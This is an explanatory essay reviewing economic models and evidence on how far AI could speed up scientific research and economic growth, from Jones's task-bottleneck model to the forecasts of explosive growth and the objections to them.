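With machines that are 10 times as productive at the tasks AI already does, the speed-up is 1.7. Making those machines infinitely productive raises it only to 2.25, but having AI take over half of the human tasks with machines that are 10 times as productive raises it to 4.1. More capable machines speed up only the tasks they already do, so the laboratory soon spends nearly all of its money on the other tasks, and there are fewer of those each time AI takes over a new one.

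Automating more tasks speeds up progress only if machines cost less than people per unit of work. The table is based on the implicit assumption that machines start out four times as cost-effective as people at the tasks they do. Even then, automating every remaining task without improving the machines would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25.

Jones also calculates that a tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half of human tasks if it were infinitely productive, 60% if it became 100 times as productive, and 80% if it became 10 times as productive. Amodei's forecast therefore fits the model only if AI does most of what biologists now do.

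Amodei does assume this. He describes AI as a virtual biologist that controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a professor directs graduate students. But when people run the experiments, AI has taken over only the directing in Jones's model, and the bench work remains a human task. So whether biology could progress ten times as fast depends heavily on robots, which so far handle liquids much better than they handle animals.

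The largest numbers in the table also depend on telescopes and buildings improving as much as AI. If half of the machine spending goes to things AI cannot improve, the limit falls under the same formula from 225 to 18 when AI takes over 90% of human tasks, and from 4 to 2.25 when it takes over 25%.

Jones expects AI to speed up some fields far more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of reasoning, so AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. Blekhman gives a biomedical example in which reading and forming hypotheses take up an illustrative 5% of a project. Doing both 100 times as fast would save less than 5% of the project's time, and the researchers would still wait 12 to 18 months for a grant and many more months to breed the right mice. However, AI can also help with analysis and writing.

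### How reliable the inputs are

The value of θ comes mainly from Jones and Ahmadpoor (2019), who studied how team members' citation records predict the success of their joint papers and patents. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic average of its members' individual impact, which gives more weight to the less-cited members. Suppose one scientist's work usually gets 100 citations and another's gets 10. The harmonic average predicts about 18 citations for a joint paper, while the arithmetic average predicts 55.

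These data leave out machines, and they may also be misleading because scientists tend to work with others of similar standing. The unequal teams may therefore be unusual cases, such as a famous scientist helping a student with a minor project. The resulting paper might get few citations because the project was minor, not because the student held it back.

Small changes in θ have large effects on the limits:

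| θ | Elasticity of substitution | Limit if AI takes over no human tasks | Limit if it takes over 25% | Limit if it takes over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 |
| -1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 |
| -2 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 |
| Minus infinity | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 15 |

Jones offers other reasons to think θ is low. A computer can do the matrix calculation for a large regression in a minute, while an economist would need a lifetime to do it by hand. Yet economics has not progressed at anything like that pace. This shows that fast arithmetic alone achieves little, but it is consistent with θ being either -1 or 0. At θ = 0, the average is geometric, and making a calculation with a weight of 1% a million times faster would raise that average by only 15%. The difference between the two values still matters, because there is no ceiling on the gains at θ = 0.

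The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed, but researchers can redesign or drop tasks. Crystallographers now often start from an AlphaFold2 prediction when no similar protein has a known structure. New tools can also create work. The economist Bronwyn Hall, who commented on Jones's paper, points out that computers transformed particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important tasks. Counting which of today's tasks AI can do therefore isn't enough to predict what share of future tasks will be automated.

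Another assumption is that the laboratory can hire more researchers at the same pay. This is reasonable for one laboratory, but when the US government raised research spending, part of the money went to higher pay for existing scientists. If a field could not add any researchers, the 2.25 limit would fall to 1.5.

Jones also calculates only the immediate speed-ups, which may not last. In chip research, each doubling of the number of transistors has taken about 14% more effort than the one before. If research suddenly became 2.25 times as fast and nothing else changed, this growing difficulty would bring the pace back to its original level after about six doublings.

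Researchers could measure many of these inputs directly. The PaperBench benchmark breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, of which the best AI system in early 2025 completed 21%. That score is badly out of date, but the method could show which tasks AI does reliably and more cheaply than people. Jones warns against relying on average scores, because a system that does nine of ten essential tasks perfectly and fails the tenth scores 90%, but the project fails unless a person does that task. Jones also suggests experiments that vary the inputs to each task, which would give an estimate of θ that includes machines.

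### AI as a search tool

Agrawal and colleagues focus on AI that helps scientists search. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks a problem suits AI when it has too many possible solutions to test them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. Finding a molecule that binds to a protein meets all three conditions.

In one model, raising the share of tested molecules that bind from 1% to 5% makes a team five times as productive, however little it used to spend on choosing molecules. In Jones's model, if choosing molecules takes a quarter of the budget, even infinitely productive AI speeds up progress by at most a factor of 1.8. Jones's model measures how cheaply a laboratory does each task, not how well, so it sets the limit on this speedup too low where AI can predict the results of experiments well.

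That condition is often not met. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to build a model that searches for porous materials that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the best candidates would bind the gas properly. One of the scientists replied that the team had not set out to identify new materials conclusively.

Agrawal and colleagues also expect scientists' judgement to remain necessary, especially where data are scarce. They describe a study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of how judges decide whom to detain before trial. The decisions were closely related to defendants' appearance, but nobody knew which features mattered. An algorithm altered photographs of defendants to make release more likely. People then described the altered faces as better groomed and fuller. The algorithm had found the pattern, but people had to put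 it into words before anyone could test it as a hypothesis.

This reliance on human judgement already looks doubtful in some fields. Agrawal and colleagues named mathematics as a field where AI struggled to produce fundamentally new insights, and OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came only seven months later. There is less evidence about AI's judgement in fields where a computer can't check the answer.

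### When reasoning is abundant and evidence is scarce

A paper by DeBardeleben, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and does not assume that people will keep an advantage in judgement. DeBardeleben calls the result a "scarcity inversion", in which reasoning becomes plentiful and progress is limited by the selection of worthwhile questions, access to the physical world, validation, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

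In DeBardeleben's example, AI agents propose 10,000 materials that might survive an extreme environment. Simulations reduce the list to 40, the programme chooses six to make, and the instrument's schedule has room for only two of them. AI could help by picking a better two, but not by proposing more materials.

DeBardeleben considers the objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning too, so AI should also speed them up, and replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made and that only an institution can supply authority. The point about measurements is convincing when existing data cannot answer the question. Authority is a less fixed limit, because an institution must still decide whether an experiment is safe but can choose to decide in a week instead of six months. Blekhman thinks that awarding grants within four weeks would save far more time than analysing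 data ten times as fast.

More reasoning can also have diminishing returns without new evidence. DeBardeleben cites a study by Pal and colleagues, who ran a system that generates scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts were no longer moving further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections between them. At that stage, an experiment or a new starting point might help more than another round.

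### More papers without more progress

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that cheap reasoning could even slow a field down. The number of papers published grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox, and compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

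Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although science had grown enormously. Another study found that the number of papers that displace earlier work has stayed roughly constant. Critics think this partly reflects changes in how scientists cite one another. The evidence suggests that science now makes less progress per paper, but it doesn't show that the extra papers caused this.

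Narayanan and Kapoor suggest how AI might slow a field's progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, and Johan Chu and James Evans found that in large fields they concentrate on already famous ones, so new ideas have more trouble getting noticed. AI may also help people keep using a wrong theory. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre still predicted the planets' positions accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. In a recent experiment, an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted them very well without learning the law of gravity.

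Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

In Jones's model, AI cannot slow research, because a laboratory uses it only where it helps. But the model covers one budget at a time, so it leaves out effects on other laboratories. For example, a laboratory that uses AI to write three times as many papers may benefit while everyone else has more to read.

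The evidence on how much AI speeds up research is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, though more productive scientists may be more likely to use AI. The study also found that AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics, but a study by Kusumegi and colleagues found that users of language models drew on a more diverse range of earlier work.

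A reader of the essay objected that it describes AI as of July 2025, whereas forecasts such as Amodei's are about much more capable systems. This is a good reply to the concern about errors, since better AI can also help people spot problems, as it did with the 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is a weaker reply to the concern about attention, because more capable AI can summarise papers, but scientists still have to choose which new ideas to spend years on.

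### Getting more from each experiment

Amodei argues, against those who expect experiments to limit progress, that AI can choose experiments better and learn more from each one, so that a second round can focus on the key questions. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If a laboratory can mix compounds, it can test half of them together, keep the half that works and divide it again. This takes only ten tests, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves about one.

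A still better design is to prepare ten different mixtures in advance, with each compound in a unique combination of them. The laboratory can then test all ten at once and identify the right compound from the pattern of results in a single round. Clever planning has reduced both the number of tests and the waiting time.

However, no plan can reliably find the compound with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests if all 1,000 are equally likely, because nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of results. AI could do better only by using existing knowledge to shorten the list. If it could rule out all but 30 compounds, five tests would be enough. In real experiments, compounds can also interfere with one another, and results can be wrong. Many experiments can't be combined like this, such as drug trials, where a doctor can't give a patient 500 drugs at once.

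The 100-week project described at the start had 50 weeks of cognitive labour, 40 of experiments and 10 of review. If AI made the cognitive labour instant, the project would take 50 weeks, a speed-up of 2. If AI also halved the number of experiments, it would take 30 weeks, a speed-up of 3.3. To finish ten times as fast, even with instant cognitive labour, the team would have to cut experiments and review from 50 weeks to 10.

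So far, there is evidence of such gains only in parts of the research process. AI seems to help drugs through Phase I trials but not Phase II, and AlphaFold2 made difficult protein structures easier to solve without increasing the total number solved.

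## From faster research to economic growth: what the models predict and why they disagree

Faster research in a few fields raises average incomes only slowly if the rest of the economy improves at its old pace. Economists who model AI and growth mostly accept this, yet their predictions range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to an economy that, in the mathematics, becomes infinitely rich before 2060. They disagree mainly about how much human work machines will take over and how soon, but also about how far plenty of what machines produce can make up for a shortage of everything else.

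### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did when the piece was written, while factories need far fewer hours of work to make almost anything. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in step with other people's, or they would find other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods, and if people still want them, they take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also affects teaching, nursing and other work that is hard to speed up.

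Suppose half of an economy's workers make goods and half provide care, and people always want the two in the same proportion. Productivity in goods rises by 10% a year, while productivity in care never changes. The economy grows by 4.8% in the first year. After 24 years, each item takes a tenth as much labour to make, so most of the workers who made goods have moved into care, leaving 9% of the workforce in goods. The same 10% improvement now adds only 0.8% to total output.

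This helps explain why great inventions have not made growth any faster. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, both before and after computers arrived. (This is the Jones who worked with Bloom on the chip study, not Benjamin Jones, who built the model of a single research field.) Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of US business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Prices fell faster than use grew, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution is below one. However, these figures end before most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could push the share up again.

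### Automating some tasks or all of them

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies Baumol's idea to AI. In its model, production consists of many essential tasks, which automation moves from people to machines. As long as people still do some of them, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good machines become at the rest. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the model can produce steady growth like that of the past 150 years.

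The result changes once machines can do everything, because the number of people no longer limits output and the economy can use what its machines produce to build more machines. Suppose the machines produce output worth 40% of their own value each year, their owners invest a fifth of that output in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by 3% a year. If better ideas double what each machine produces, the stock grows by 11% a year, and a second doubling raises growth to 27%.

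If ideas improve at a steady pace, growth keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. If machines also do the research, more output brings better ideas sooner, and under some conditions the model predicts infinite output by a particular date. No real economy could produce infinite output, so something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to slow growth first.

### What unlimited software or thinking would add

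Charles Jones calls essential tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. One example is the rubber seal that failed in 1986, causing the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode. To show how much weak links matter, Jones argues that unlimited software would make us about 2% richer, because software makes up about 2% of GDP.

The calculation is short if the elasticity is 0.5, because output is then a harmonic average of the tasks. One divided by output is a sum to which each task contributes in proportion to its share of spending. Unlimited software removes 2% of that sum and leaves 98%, so output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or 1.02. For a share s and any elasticity σ (sigma) below one, the formula is:

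new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. Unlimited cognitive labour then raises output by 50% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by only 19% if it is 0.3, the value they prefer.

The estimate in Jones's essay has also moved towards the lower figure. An early version put the gain from automating cognitive labour at roughly 50% over a decade, according to Thinking A.I.des' *The Compounding Fail*. The version published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026 puts it at 19%, according to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. The published version assumes cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, which would fit an elasticity of 0.2.

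The formula assumes that the amount of other work stays the same, so the office workers whom AI replaces do nothing else. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, those tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs. The exponent in the formula would then rise to 1/(1 − σ), and the gains would be much larger:

| What becomes unlimited | Share of output | Elasticity | Gain if other work stays the same | Gain if freed workers and equipment move |
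|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 0.75 | 238% | 406% |
| Cognitive labour | 50% | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

A gain of 125% means 2.25 times as much output. That matches Benjamin Jones's limit for a single laboratory, which can likewise move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. An economy adjusts more slowly because workers need time to retrain; an accountant can't become an electrician within a year. The smaller gain is therefore a better estimate for the first few years, and the larger gain is a better estimate of what might follow if people can retrain.

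### What past automation contributed

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth since 1950. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself saves no money. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do.

To measure how many tasks had switched from people to machines, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks that had been essential for at least 75 years and judge how far firms had automated each one over time. Based on its answers, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

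When people have fewer tasks to cover, more of them can work on each one. With an elasticity of 0.3, this raises what Jones and Tonetti call labour-augmenting productivity by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. That accounts for all of the actual rise of 2.3% a year, so none of it came from people getting better at a given task. The growth in total factor productivity, 1.2% a year, must therefore have come from machines. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

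They then suppose that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. As in Baumol's example, spending would have shifted away from the tasks machines did well, until almost none of it went to machines. In this calculation, productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower.

This percentage is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It falls to 57% with an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134% with an elasticity of 0.5, which would mean that productivity had declined. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and people and other sources account for almost all of the growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (February 2026), a summary of their talk, put automation's share of past economic growth at "around half".

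### Two projections and three drafts

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Firms spend a fixed share of output on research, which improves machines, and the machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One projection assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the past. The other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

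The results have changed from draft to draft. The table takes the first two columns from versions of the paper and the last from slides that Jones presented in May:

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | Not given |
| Income above trend in 2040, past pace | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Income above trend in 2060, past pace | 19% | 13% | 15% |
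| Annual growth in 2040, computer-industry pace | Not given | 9.6% | 13% |

At the past pace, annual growth rises from 2% to about 3% over several decades, and no revision has changed that result much. At the computer-industry pace, income in the March draft becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones expects his essay to "prove to be incorrect on many dimensions" (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI links, 8/21/2026*).

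Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number the paper calls Φ (phi). When total output rises by 1%, research spending rises too, and the resulting ideas and machines eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. If Φ is above one, each round of growth leads to a bigger one, as in AI software when r is above one. Φ is 0.95 at the past pace of automation and 2.06 at the computer-industry pace. Because 0.95 is close to one, the estimate of past automation is important here too. If the true rate was half the estimate, Φ would be about 0.6 by the paper's rough formula.

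Long-run growth also depends on whether people will always have to do some tasks. If people must always do 5% of the tasks and machines become infinitely productive at the rest, output rises about 3.6-fold in total. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. At the past pace of automation, it would take about 75 years to tell from growth figures whether the economy was heading for this outcome or for explosive growth.

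### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make the world economy grow by roughly 30% a year, about ten times as fast as it does now. Their main argument is about returns to scale. An economy with twice as many workers and machines, using the same ideas, can produce about twice as much. It will also produce more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so in the long run its output more than doubles.

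For most of history, economic growth worked as a feedback loop, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because a company can use the output of existing AI workers to build more of them.

The number of AI workers could also grow quickly. Suppose a machine that can do any job costs $100,000 and produces $50,000 a year after upkeep. If its owners spend half of that on more machines, the number of machines grows 25% a year and doubles about every three years. A human population that grows 1% a year takes 70 years to double. Erdil and Besiroglu add that output could jump if machines took over many tasks quickly.

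They weigh nine counterarguments and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They are especially unsure about regulation and physical bottlenecks. In the example, if sites and electricity ran short, each new machine might produce less than $50,000, and growth would slow.

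A shortage in one field need not stop the feedback if other fields can supply part of that feedback. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) model research as a network in which progress in one sector helps others. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, they find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks as long as automation spreads fast enough.

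Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software helps researchers find a further 0.6%, that 0.6% helps them find 0.36%, and so on. The improvements shrink and add up to 2.5%. Now suppose each 1% improvement in software also leads to a 0.5% improvement in chips, and each 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. The combined improvement in each round is then 1.1 times as large as in the last, so progress accelerates even though neither field could sustain it alone. Higher economic output can strengthen this loop by funding more chips and research.

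The two camps disagree less about the theory than about how long the last essential tasks will still require humans. Jones also thinks explosive growth is theoretically possible if machines do all research tasks, and it occurs in some of his projections with Tonetti.

### Objections to the weak-links projections

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the building blocks of Jones and Tonetti's model would have been familiar ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally at all tasks, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at whatever holds them back, because they would gain most from solving it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model a similar response in *Data-Driven Automation*. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment shifts towards those where machines have the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

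The past figures already include some of this effect, because inventors have long worked on expensive bottlenecks. The high pay of hand weavers helped make the power loom viable, but cotton growers waited until the 1940s for a practical picking machine. Coey's objection therefore matters most if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than before.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, which companies could add by investing. This alone would change little, because companies in the model can already accumulate machines, and a machine can fully replace people at any task it can do cheaply. Digital workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that ordinary machines can't. A more serious gap is that machines in the model don't help people with the tasks they keep. For example, an electrician who uses AI to find a fault faster would relieve a bottleneck without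 being replaced.

Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed, so they leave out growth from entirely new kinds of goods. They argue that when every task is essential, adding a new one can easily reduce output. They treat a new invention as a better way of doing an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. They tried a version with new goods, which gave many of the same predictions, but they have not published its results in detail.

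Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, mainly disputes the assumed speed of automation. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of general-purpose AI. McCluskey argues that progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks will stop mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour.

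This criticism of the data is fair, but the evidence for the robots is much weaker. The benchmarks McCluskey relies on mostly measure work on computers. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US government's 2005 desert race for them. Even without human bottlenecks, an elasticity below one would still matter, because scarce energy or land could hold back the machines.

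In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts' forecasts differ mostly because experts disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about the timing of AI progress. Better predictions of what AI will be able to do would therefore not settle the dispute.

### The next few years

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, gives the lowest well-known estimate. It multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu expected that within ten years companies would find AI profitable for about 4.6% of tasks and save an average of about 14% on them. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these inputs and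 got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

The formula is reasonable for small changes, but the inputs are old. Acemoglu took his figures for the savings from early experiments with AI tools, run before agents could finish a day's programming work. He thought even these figures might be too high, because the experiments mostly covered easy tasks. The estimate also leaves out discoveries that AI might make, and a forecast like Amodei's depends on those discoveries.

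*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to compare three scenarios with different assumptions, in which AI raises US GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. The third scenario requires AI to do almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and annual growth reaches 15%. Its 32% gain exceeds the 19% that Jones and Tonetti's formula gives for unlimited cognitive labour. In the newer model, the elasticity is 0.5, displaced workers can change occupations, and investors can add capital. Many workers cannot move in time, so nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

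Faster research raises labour productivity surprisingly little, by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, because research still needs physical work and new ideas build up slowly. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound, since their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce an explosion. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's research institute published the paper, and the company would benefit if people expected AI to be transformative, but the small research effect does not favour it.

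GDP also misses part of what research produces. Conversable Economist notes that health gains from AI-based research could matter more to people than the extra growth. For example, a cheap generic drug that adds years to people's lives may hardly appear in GDP.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.

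Electric motors took a long time to raise factory productivity, which supports their view. This delay also suggests that Jones and Tonetti's near-term figures are too high, because firms in the model automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. However, the historical automation rate already reflects past delays. AI companies have also reorganised their own work around AI agents within about a year, although few other employers have as much expertise or as strong a reason to hurry.

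### What would count against each prediction

| Source | Key assumption | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Tasks are essential, and people still do some of them | The hardest tasks to improve limit growth | Growth stays far above 2% while the remaining human tasks improve no faster than before |
| Charles Jones | Cognitive labour is abundant but a poor substitute for other inputs | Unlimited cognitive labour adds 19% to output | Computing's share of income keeps rising as its price falls |
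| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | Machines take over about 2% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Machines take over tasks several times as fast for years |
| Jones, computer-industry pace | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Growth of 13% a year by 2040 | Growth is still close to 2% in the mid-2030s |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace nearly all human labour, and companies can build more of it | Growth of about 30% a year is plausible | Machines do nearly all work more cheaply than people, but growth stays in single digits |
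| Davidson and colleagues | Automated research in one field speeds up others | Growth can explode despite bottlenecks | AI does most software and chip research, but progress in both slows |
| Acemoglu | AI affects few tasks and saves little on each | Less than 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year | AI adds half a point or more for several years |
| Korinek and colleagues | Physical work limits research | Faster research adds under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 | New discoveries alone add several percent by 2030 |
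| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Organisations change more slowly than AI does | Institutions set the pace of AI's effects | Most industries reorganise and raise output within a year or two of each new capability |
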